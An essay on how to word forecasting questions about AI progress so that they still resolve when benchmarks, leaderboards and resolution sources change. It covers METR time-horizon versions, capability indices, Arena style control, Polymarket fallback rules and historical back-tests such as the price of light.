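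A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than the human on tasks they complete. The human is also closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to an experienced employee who already knows the project. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

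### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

Version 1.0, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some had scoring errors. It also moved its tests to different software. The announcement gives both values for seven systems:

| System | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
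|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A question about whether GPT-5 had reached a three-hour time horizon would resolve No under version 1.0 and Yes under version 1.1, although the model was the same. The new values mostly lie within the old margins of error, which were very wide. But a threshold question usually resolves on the central estimate, so a change well within the margin can reverse the answer.

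The trend also changed, with the horizon for models released since 2023 doubling every 165 days in version 1.0 and every 131 days in version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity. METR considers the new tasks better overall and the change worth making, but it alters what a forecaster has to predict if the question says only "METR's time horizon".

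### Linking two versions of a measure

To compare results from two versions, an analyst can run the same systems on both and estimate how one scale maps onto the other. The simplest form of this linking is

g(new) = a + b·g(old) + error.

The function g puts the scores on a suitable scale. For time horizons, the base-2 logarithm is a natural choice because each doubling adds 1. The constant a raises or lowers all the scores together, and the error term covers how individual systems deviate from the overall relationship. The slope b shows whether the new version stretches or compresses the old scale. If b is 1, every new horizon is a fixed multiple of the old one, and doubling times stay the same. If b is above 1, the same improvement in AI produces faster growth on the new scale.

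Costa estimated b at 1.206 for the change from version 1.0 to 1.1, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, using seven shared systems. If a forecaster correctly predicts three doublings on the old scale, an eightfold rise, the horizon on the new scale doubles 3 × 1.206 = 3.62 times, which is about a 12-fold rise. The ends of the interval for b give rises of about eightfold and 18-fold. If the question resolves on the new version, the forecaster will seem to have underestimated the rise by about a third, even though the forecast was correct on the scale that existed when the question opened.

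METR's trend figures are consistent with a slope of this size. If b stretches the scale, it should shorten doubling times by the same factor, and METR's doubling times of 165 and 131 days differ by a factor of 1.26. This comparison uses many of the same models, so it adds little independent evidence. The seven pairs in the table also give a slope of about 1.26. Costa's slope of 1.206, based on figures retrieved in August, may differ because METR revised its version 1.1 figures in March 2026 to fix a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons. According to METR, the fix lowered those horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

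The estimated slope depends heavily on the two old GPT-4 models. Without them, the other five pairs in the table give a slope of about 1.03, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but this always keeps at least one of the GPT-4 models, which have similar horizons. For the five newer systems, the change looks more like a general increase of about 23% than a stretch. With a slope of 1.03, three old doublings become an 8.5-fold rise instead of a 12-fold one. Five systems are too few to show whether the change is a general increase or a stretch, so a forecaster interested in today's best models should allow for both.

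More shared systems would make it possible to detect smaller differences in slope. Costa calculates that seven give an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A 10% difference has a small effect over three doublings, changing an eightfold rise to about 9.8-fold, but over ten doublings it doubles the final figure.

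The shared systems should range from weak to strong, because it is hard to estimate a slope from similar scores. Such a range is hard to get after a test has changed. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to their scaffold. An owner who expects to replace a benchmark should test a wide range of systems on the new version while developers still offer the old models.

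The slope also depends on the choice of g. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with different questions and more answer options. The slope was 0.976 on the logit scale, 1.312 on the raw percentages and 1.984 on their logarithms. MMLU-Pro appears only to shift the difficulty on the logit scale, but it seems to double the rate of progress on the logarithmic scale. Any rule for converting scores therefore has to specify the scale as well as the systems.

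### Equal multiples are not equally hard

A time-horizon chart uses a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether the two are equally hard to achieve. The usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, fitted it to METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and tested how well each method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The flexible curve did better on all 12 accuracy measures.

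The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks across that range were about equally difficult for AI systems. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the flat region, the curve was close to a straight line.

This may explain the GPT-4 results. The horizons of both GPT-4 models lie in the flat region, where a slight change in success rates can move the estimate by many minutes, so the fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may reflect almost no difference in measured ability. If so, the two models that pull the slope furthest from 1 are also among those whose horizons are least informative about ability. Linking the versions through ability scores, which the flat region distorts less, might give a smaller stretch.

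Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on the tasks without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the original METR chart, and were closer to it than the time horizons they had calculated. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress on these tasks but a less accurate guide to how many hours of human work an AI can handle.

They see no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship will continue for longer tasks. The relationship also holds less well in some other fields. They cite METR's own work on understanding videos and a study of a broad range of economic tasks, both of which found that the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. A question writer interested in accountants or lawyers should not assume that a time horizon for software applies to their work.

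### Above 16 hours

Version 1.1 began to run out of difficult tasks almost immediately. None of its tasks took people more than about 30 hours, and only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated.

The estimates became very sensitive to details of the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR published a test of how much reasonable changes to the analysis would move that figure. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced the estimate to seven hours and 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

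METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, including the few it had really failed, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Those failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the point where it crossed 50%. Removing them made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A question that depends on the 50% horizon can therefore move towards No because a model became more reliable on easy tasks.

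On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, describes predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The forecast therefore put nearly 80% probability on horizons above 16 hours, which version 1.1 could not measure reliably. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, but version 1.1 could not have been used to measure by how much.

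METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A doubling time from the new tasks is hard to compare with earlier ones, which already differed from each other. METR first became known for a figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while version 1.1 gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A new figure can't show that AI progress has sped up or slowed down unless the versions are linked and the figures cover a common period.

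Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set also includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks are probably more relevant to forecasting the automation of research. But they add judgement to a measure that had relied on automatic scoring, and a single slope may not capture the change if some systems are good at software and bad at judgement.

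Forecasters can rely less on exact hours by predicting the doubling time instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times behind the horizons and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that affect all tasks alike mostly cancel out when calculating a growth rate, but stronger human testers on the harder tasks could still bias it, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for that. METR's switch from version 1.0 to 1.1 changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 21%, more than any of these variations.

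Even a reliable past growth rate is not enough to predict future growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Combined capability indices

A capability index avoids dependence on any one test by combining many. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds with item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that examiners use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

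score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the available scores.

The method can extend a scale after a benchmark saturates. Suppose s is 1 for two tests, and a model scores 90% on the easier one and 10% on the harder one. The logits of those scores are 2.2 and −2.2, so the harder test is 4.4 units more difficult. A later model scores 60% on the harder test and never takes the easier one. Its logit is 0.4, which puts it 4.8 units above the difficulty of the easier test and 2.6 units above the first model. The first model links the two tests because it took both, much as the seven shared systems linked METR's two versions.

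An index can also include results from several organisations, which would reduce reliance on a single source. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit came from METR's version 1.1, so a flaw shared by METR's tasks would affect all 52. The whole record was less varied than one split equally between two sources.

An index relies on several assumptions. The simple version treats capability as a single quantity, so a model that improves at mathematics and gets worse at writing receives one number that describes neither change. The choice of benchmarks determines which skills count. Missing scores can bias the result if developers publish mainly their best ones. Adding a benchmark or correcting an old score requires refitting the whole index, which can change the values of models that nobody has retested. The formula also assumes that a capable enough model can score 100%,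 so it fails when a test contains errors. Costa adds that, in simulations, rankings from this kind of method were unstable when the sample of AI systems was small or the systems were similar.

An index also has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to an outside measure such as human time, but this makes the result harder to interpret. A five-point rise is meaningful only relative to other models on the same index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

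Some analysts convert index scores to hours to make them easier to understand. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. That may well explain part of the gap, since METR itself says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. But the conversion also extends the relationship between index scores and time horizons to very capable models, for which version 1.1 gave few reliable horizons. The ratios don't show how much each problem contributes, so a question about AI at work should use workplace data.

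Companies also run their own indices, which outsiders may be unable to check. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding on AECI, an index Anthropic uses. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence of this. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. A question about whether AECI will reach a certain value could be easy to resolve, but forecasters would have to trust the value Anthropic reports.

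### Rules for naming a versioned measure

A forecasting question can still use a measure that its owner revises, as long as the question's criteria cover the revisions. Costa proposes that any dated forecast should include its exact target, the version of the test and how that version links to others, the model's tools and computing budget, and how far the forecast's sources depend on one another. The following rules address most of these items for forecasting questions.

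- **Name the version and the statistic.** "The central estimate of the 50% time horizon in METR's version 1.1" is clear enough to resolve. "METR's time horizon" is not.
- **Say whether corrections count.** The criteria can use the value first published or the value on display on the resolution date. A first published value lets a threshold question close at once. The later value is more accurate, but a correction like METR's in March could reverse an answer that seemed settled.
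- **Keep thresholds within the reliable range.** For version 1.1 this means below 16 hours, and preferably well below. If forecasters need a higher range, the author should wait for a version that can measure it, or ask when the owner will first report a horizon above the current limit.
- **Separate a model's release from its measurement.** METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it skips some important models. A question about models released in 2027 could accept results published by the end of March 2028. It should also say that unmeasured models don't count.
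- **Measure growth within one version.** A doubling time that starts in one version and ends in another mixes progress with the change of scale. The criteria should require the same version for the first and last values, even if that means using re-measured figures for old models.
- **Write the conversion rule before the new version appears.** The old version should decide the question as long as someone still runs it. Otherwise the criteria can accept the owner's published link, or specify g and require every system with a score on both versions.

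The last rule needs to allow for uncertainty, because few conversions will have the 23 to 31 shared systems needed for a precise slope. Suppose a question asked whether a system would reach four hours on METR's version 1.0. Four hours converts to about 5.8 hours on version 1.1 if the calculation uses all seven pairs in METR's announcement, but to about 5.0 if it uses only the five newer systems. A new result of nine hours would be a fairly safe Yes, and one of three hours a fairly safe No. At 5.4 hours, the resolution would depend on whether the calculation should include two GPT-4 models from 2023. The criteria should therefore set a margin around the converted threshold and state whether a result inside it resolves No or annuls the question.

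A question about training compute should likewise list the stages of training that count, say whose figure decides the outcome, and state what happens if the developer never publishes one. Resolving to No by default suits a question about what companies will disclose. Annulment is better for a question about how much compute they used, because a default of No would treat undisclosed compute as if it had never been used.

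## Choosing a resolution source and planning for its loss

A question can fail even when its answer is public, because its criteria rely on a website that has closed or changed. This matters less when the source only records facts that exist elsewhere. If a website that collects test scores from research papers closes, for example, someone can still check the papers. Other sources create the facts they publish. OpenAI's persuasion rating existed only because OpenAI issued it, and a ranking based on a website's own votes exists only while the website calculates it. The best backup for such a source is usually a saved copy.

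### The loss of Papers with Code

Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their software and listed the best scores on thousands of benchmarks. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. Metaculus still has unresolved questions, due in mid-December 2026, about two image-recognition tests that Papers with Code tracked.

ImageNet tests how well a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and top-1 accuracy is the share it gets right on its first guess. A Metaculus question from 2020 asks for the best top-1 accuracy on several dates, and the median forecast for December 2026 was 93.7%. In the one-shot version of miniImageNet, a smaller test, a model sees one labelled picture from each of a few categories and then sorts new pictures into them. A Metaculus question from 2021 asks for the best one-shot score but counts only models "not trained on extra data", and its latest estimate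 was 90.5%. That question stopped taking forecasts in April 2025, three months before Papers with Code closed, so its 38 forecasters couldn't respond to the closure.

Neither question's title names a website. The original papers can still settle both questions if the detailed rules treat Papers with Code as a convenient place to look, but Metaculus may have to annul the questions if the rules make the site's tables the only authority. An earlier question in the same tournament, about a test of labelling street scenes called Cityscapes, suggests that the site was not always the final authority. Prieto noted that the question's answer did not match the figure on Papers with Code, which was still running at the time.

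Going back to the papers will take more work, partly because Papers with Code also recorded which models had used extra training data, and that can change the answer. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020) resolved at 86.78% in June 2021, although Google researchers had already reported 90.2% using extra images. The question's rules must have excluded such models, although the restriction isn't in its title. Anyone settling a question with the same restriction in December 2026 will have to find out how each leading model was trained, and many developers no longer disclose this.

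### Why the miniImageNet score stopped moving

An earlier Metaculus question about the best one-shot miniImageNet score came due in December 2024. The community median was 88.1% and the result was 86.11%, the same figure Metaculus had recorded for February 2023.

| Date | Median forecast | Best score recorded |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 83.0% | 84.81% |
| January 2022 | 83.7% | 84.81% |
| February 2023 | 89.3% | 86.11% |
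| December 2024 | 88.1% | 86.11% |

The first two medians are Metaculus' weighted forecasts, as Prieto reported them, and the other two are plain community medians. Forecasters first underestimated the score and then expected growth that never appeared in the record. Papers with Code closed seven months after the last of these dates, so its closure can't explain this.

The most likely explanation is that researchers had moved on to methods that the rules excluded. By 2022, many of them started with a large model already trained on outside images, and some of these systems scored above 90%. A model that has seen millions of pictures is no longer learning a category from a single example in the original sense. The ban on extra data preserved that sense, but it meant the question measured an approach that researchers were working on less and less. If this is right, 86.11% was a fair answer to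 the restricted question but a poor guide to what AI could do.

Someone may also have missed a better result. Unlike the February 2023 question's title, the December 2024 title doesn't mention a ban on extra data. If the December 2024 rules allowed extra data, 86.11% was too low.

Other trackers can't settle this by themselves. Wizwand's *SOTA Few-shot Image Classification benchmarks and papers with code* lists a best miniImageNet score of 99.07%, but not how many examples the model saw or whether it had used extra data. Wizwand also lists the dataset again under a slightly different spelling, with "Adult (human)" as the best method. Scores also depend on the number of categories. On a version with ten categories, the best score in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on Mini-Imagenet 10-way (1-shot)* is only 68.5%. Showing that 86.11% was wrong would require a paper that used the right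 settings and appeared before the deadline.

### Two successors to one website

Papers With Code 2 is a community website built from the old site's archived data. A second successor uses the original name, at a web address one letter shorter. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes this revival, which Niels, who works at the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, launched in May 2026. A week later, the site had about 3,000 results, and Niels was adding more, starting with models in one of Hugging Face's software libraries. When someone submits a paper, AI fills in details such as its test results. Some tables include more than one measure, such as speed and accuracy, so the top entry may depend on which column the reader sorts by.

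A question that names only "Papers with Code" could refer to a site with the old name or one with the old data. This matters for miniImageNet because the best results on small academic tests often come from research projects that a library of popular models doesn't include. A question writer can reduce the risk by accepting a successor only if it gives the same earlier answers under the same rules, which were 84.81% for June 2021 and 86.11% for February 2023. The successor should also contain recent results for the test, since a copy of the old archive would pass the first check even if it were no longer updated.

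### One leaderboard with two winners

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, creates the fact that its questions ask about. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then estimates a strength for each model. If the strengths of models A and B are a and b, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The model with the highest strength comes first. But voters are also influenced by presentation, and a long answer with headings and bold text may win even if its content is no better. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the leaderboard, introduced an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it accounts for the length of the answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

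P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz))),

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length. The number γ shows how strongly length affects votes, and Arena estimates it from the votes themselves. Dividing by the total length makes a gap of 20 tokens almost irrelevant between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (z = 0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 (z = 0.33).

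Suppose A beats B in 52% of votes, and A's answers are 600 tokens long while B's are 400. Without the adjustment, a − b = ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08, so A ranks higher. With the adjustment, z is 0.2, and if γ is 0.6, length accounts for 0.12. That leaves a − b = −0.04, so B ranks higher on the same votes.

When LMSYS first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first on difficult requests. Li and colleagues warn that the adjustment may also discount some real quality, because answers that explain their reasoning tend to be both longer and better. A question about what users prefer should use the unadjusted scores. The adjusted scores measure content more closely, though still imperfectly.

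Style control began as an option and had apparently become the default by August 2025. That month, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that the search leaderboard would show unadjusted scores by default, as an exception while Arena studied how style affects search. Polymarket soon had markets on both settings. According to the rules republished on the website Accrue, *Which company has top AI model end of September?* used scores with style control on, and *Which company has best AI model end of October?* used scores with it off. Google won both, so the two settings can agree. But traders exchanged $4.7 million in the October market, and anyone who checked the leaderboard at its default setting would have seen the wrong ranking.

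Arena can change how it calculates scores even if a question specifies the leaderboard setting. In July 2025, it gave more weight to votes on models that appear less often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. In May 2026, it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison and said it would add earlier ones going back to March. It also corrected these votes for two biases, one of which favoured the answer on the left. A score with style control off may still include other adjustments. A question that stays open for a year should normally accept such revisions, because outsiders don't have all the votes and can't recalculate scores under the old method.

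### Which model is on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Arena, where it ranked second. It differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released to the public. Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version, which ranked about 32nd, and tightened its policy.

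If the customised model had ranked first on a market's resolution date, Meta would have had a good claim to win under rules based only on which company "owns" the top-scoring model. A reader who wanted to know which company offered the best model to the public would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The criteria can prevent this by requiring the scored version to be available to the public on the day the scores are checked.

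The problem affected more than one entry. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. When a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best, its score tends to be partly luck. They also found that 205 of 243 public models were no longer being actively compared, although Arena's official list of retired models had only 47. A question about a particular model's rank therefore needs a rule for how it resolves if Arena removes the model.

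Entries can also be too similar for a question to be informative. In August 2026, traders in Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* gave Claude Opus 5 on its "high" setting a 53% chance and the same model on "max" 45%. They were almost certain Anthropic would win, so the market mostly measured their uncertainty about which setting voters would prefer. Grouping a model's settings into one entry would have fixed this.

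Polymarket has improved its rules for ties. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows that in April 2026, Polymarket broke tied scores by alphabetical order. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* shows that by May, the rules used Arena's rank first, then the unrounded score, and alphabetical order only as a last resort. The switch to rank probably changes little. Arena bases ranks on margins of error, so the model with the highest score should always be among those tied for first. The main improvement is the use of unrounded scores, which tie much less often than rounded ones.

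### Testing Polymarket's fallback wording

Polymarket's rules cover the loss of Arena. In Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, if the source is unavailable when it is checked, the market "will remain open until the leaderboard comes back online". If the source is "permanently unavailable", the market will resolve using "another resolution source". Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has almost the same wording.

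The first clause works for an outage of a few hours. But if the leaderboard went offline on 31 December and came back on 14 January, a model that first appeared on 8 January could win a market about the end of December. A copy saved on 30 December would be one day early, which is usually a much smaller error.

It is also unclear when a loss becomes permanent. In August 2025, most people would have said that Papers with Code was gone for good. A question with Polymarket's wording might then have resolved from another source, or it might have stayed open until May 2026, when traders could have argued that the new site meant the old one was "back online". The rules could remove this doubt by setting a deadline, for example by treating a source as lost after 14 days offline, even if it later returns.

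Neither clause covers a source that stays online but stops showing the required information. For example, Arena could remove the unadjusted ranking or merge its text leaderboard into another one. A name change is less serious. The rules for the end of 2026 still use the leaderboard's old name and address, but everyone can tell which leaderboard they refer to.

The phrase "another resolution source" leaves the most room for dispute, because whoever chooses the replacement ranking may be choosing the winner. If a challenge leads to a vote, token holders can already see who would win under each source. Naming the backup source before trading starts avoids this.

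### What to write down in advance

For a ranking that changes daily, the criteria should specify a date, an hour and a time zone, and make a copy saved at that moment decisive. The August 2026 market made saving the right copy easier by naming a page that always shows scores without style control, because on a page with a switch, an automatic archive may save only the default view. A site's downloadable data is a useful second backup but may be out of date. In the Hugging Face discussion *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that Arena's published data lacked a Gemini model that was in the top ten on the live page. Someone from Arena then updated the file by hand.

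A single reading also makes the result depend on which models lead that day. A question can instead ask whether a company will reach first place at any time during the year, as Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* did. That format needs a record of the whole year, because a model might lead for one afternoon and lose first place before anyone saves a copy of the rankings.

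Benchmark scores need a different rule, because results often take time to reach a tracker. The criteria can count any result published by the deadline and allow another three months to find it. The list of sources should start with the original papers, then the benchmark's own leaderboard, then a named tracker. Results from every source must use the same settings, including the number of examples and the rule on extra data.

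A fallback clause for a question about Arena at the end of 2027 might read:

> This question resolves according to Arena's overall text ranking with style control off at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2027. If the page is unavailable, the resolver will use the latest public copy from the previous seven days. If there is no such copy, the resolver will use Arena's own data file for the same period. If Arena no longer publishes this ranking, or if none of these sources exists, the resolver will annul the question. The question's named resolver decides whether a source meets these conditions.

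Under this clause, the resolver only decides whether a copy is genuine and recent enough. Asking a person, or a council as a last resort, to decide which company really had the best model would create a new question that forecasters never agreed to answer. For the same reason, the clause annuls the question instead of switching to a different ranking. A writer who cares more about getting an answer could name a second ranking in advance, but forecasters would then have to predict both rankings and the chance that Arena fails.

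## Testing a draft against past changes in technology

A fallback clause covers only the failures its author thought of. To find others, the author can pick an earlier change in technology and write the question that someone with a similar interest would have asked before it, using only what people knew at the time. The author then tries to resolve that question from records of what happened. If the old question fails, the new draft may have the same weakness. This back-test can expose wording that works only while a technology stays the same, but it can't predict how AI will change.

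### Candles, fuel and light

George Washington calculated that burning one candle made of spermaceti, a waxy whale oil, for five hours a night would cost £8 a year. That is well over $1,000 in today's money, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Someone then who wondered whether ordinary families would ever be able to read in the evening might have asked what the candle would cost in 200 years. By that time, people had long since switched to gas, kerosene and finally electricity, so the candle's price had nothing to do with the cost of reading at night. A question about the price of lamp fuel would have been little better, because newer lamps get far more light from the same energy.

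In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) instead estimated the price of a fixed amount of light back to Babylonian times. His unit is the lumen-hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours every hour. In one experiment, Nordhaus burned nine kilograms of wood and measured the light with a meter. The fire lasted three hours, while an eggcup of sesame oil in a Roman lamp burned all day and gave a steadier, brighter light.

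The study became the first chapter of a 1996 book on new products. *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) reports that the price of light in 1992, unadjusted for inflation, was one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Nordhaus estimates that a traditional price index overstates the growth in that price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, so such an index would have put the 1992 price at three to five times the 1800 level.

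Washington's question can still be answered if it asks about an amount of light instead of a candle. The lumen did not exist yet, but "as much light as one candle gives" would have been clear enough. A candle that burns five hours a night produces about 23,700 lumen-hours a year. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* puts the British price of a million lumen-hours in 2023 at £2.15, in 2000 prices, so a year of Washington's candlelight now costs about five pence.

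A forecasting question should measure the service, such as lighting, rather than the device that provides it. Candles gave 28 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of energy in 1700 and 80 in 1900. Gas lighting improved from 68 to 880 between 1800 and 1950, but electric lighting reached the thousands. A question about any one source would have missed the largest gains, which came from switching to another.

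The author still has to decide what to ask about the service. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while each person used 6,500 times more of it. Together, these figures suggest that spending per person may have roughly doubled. Someone who asked whether people would spend less on light could have gotten a correct No and wrongly concluded that light had not become cheaper.

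Some devices change so little that a question can safely name them. Nails, for example, have barely changed in form in three centuries. *The Price of Nails since 1700* compares them directly and finds that their real price fell by a factor of about 15 from its peak. A question about the price of nails would have survived, but one about hand-forged nails would not, because manufacturers changed how they made them.

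### How price indices join old goods to new ones

Government statisticians meet this problem whenever one product replaces another. Suppose a price index tracks an oil lamp, and the index rises from 100 to 110 as the lamp's price rises from $10 to $11. The agency then switches to an electric lamp that costs $22 and gives four times as much light. It prices both lamps in the same month and treats the whole price gap as a difference in quality, so the switch leaves the index at 110. If the electric lamp later falls to $20, the index returns to 100, as if prices hadn't changed, although the amount of light that used to cost $10 now costs $5.

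This method, called chaining, assumes that the price difference between the old and new products in the month of the switch matches the difference in their value to buyers. In the example, the electric lamp cost twice as much and gave four times the light, so the index left out a halving in the price of light. Leaving out the link can be worse. If travellers from Lisbon to Luanda will pay twice the ship's fare to fly, an index that switches directly to the air fare will show the cost of the journey doubling, even though the travellers consider the flight worth the extra money.

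Price indexes can also be wrong because they add new products late. According to Bresnahan and Gordon, the US consumer price index did not include cars until 1935 or video recorders until 1987, about a decade after they began selling in volume. Prices often fall fastest when a product is new, so the index can miss the steepest declines. Adjusted for quality and inflation, car prices fell about 5% a year from 1906 to 1940, and faster in the first decade.

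Some products have no predecessor to link to. One solution is to estimate a "virtual price", the price at which nobody would have bought the product, and treat its launch as a fall from that price to the actual one. The economist Jerry Hausman did this for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios and estimated a virtual price about twice the actual price. If other new cereals were similar, the official index could be overstating cereal prices by as much as 25%. Sceptics might reply that people who buy a new cereal mostly eat it in place of another.

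A chained series can keep a forecasting question answerable, but it may leave out the jump the question's author most wanted to know about. Running the same AI systems on two versions of a test reduces this risk, because it measures the gap between the versions instead of assuming its size.

Nordhaus's method is less reliable for goods other than light. Official figures show American real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus guessed how much price indices had missed for other goods and got a rise of between 40-fold and 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten calculated that average income in 1800, in 1991 dollars, would have been about $1,300 by the official figures, $430 by the lower estimate and $90 by the higher one. Bresnahan and Gordon thought these results strained belief. Light suits the method because people want much the same thing from a candle and a bulb, and a meter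 can measure it. A car is harder to measure because it changed the cost, speed, comfort and flexibility of travel together, and no single unit covers all four.

### Processor clock speed

For decades, the easiest way to describe a computer's speed was its processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it runs each second. In 2002, someone forecasting how powerful computers would become might have asked when a desktop processor would reach 10 gigahertz, or 10 billion cycles a second. Two years later Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip, largely because faster clocks produced too much heat. Chipmakers put several processing cores on each chip instead, and programmers moved suitable work to graphics chips. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 peaked at about 6 gigahertz, so the question would still be open, and a reader could mistake the long wait for a halt in computing progress.

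Apple's iMac Pro shows how far clock speed and total output had diverged. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) notes that the computer had a clock speed of 3.2 gigahertz, which the post equates with about 3 billion operations a second, but that a more expensive version could perform 11 trillion. The post attributes the higher number to the 18 processor cores, though it is actually Apple's figure for the graphics chip. A question about whether a desktop computer would perform a trillion operations a second by 2019 would therefore resolve No by clock speed and Yes by total output. Both figures fell far short of the prediction under review, in which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected an affordable machine to perform 20 million billion operations a second, about 1,800 times the higher figure.

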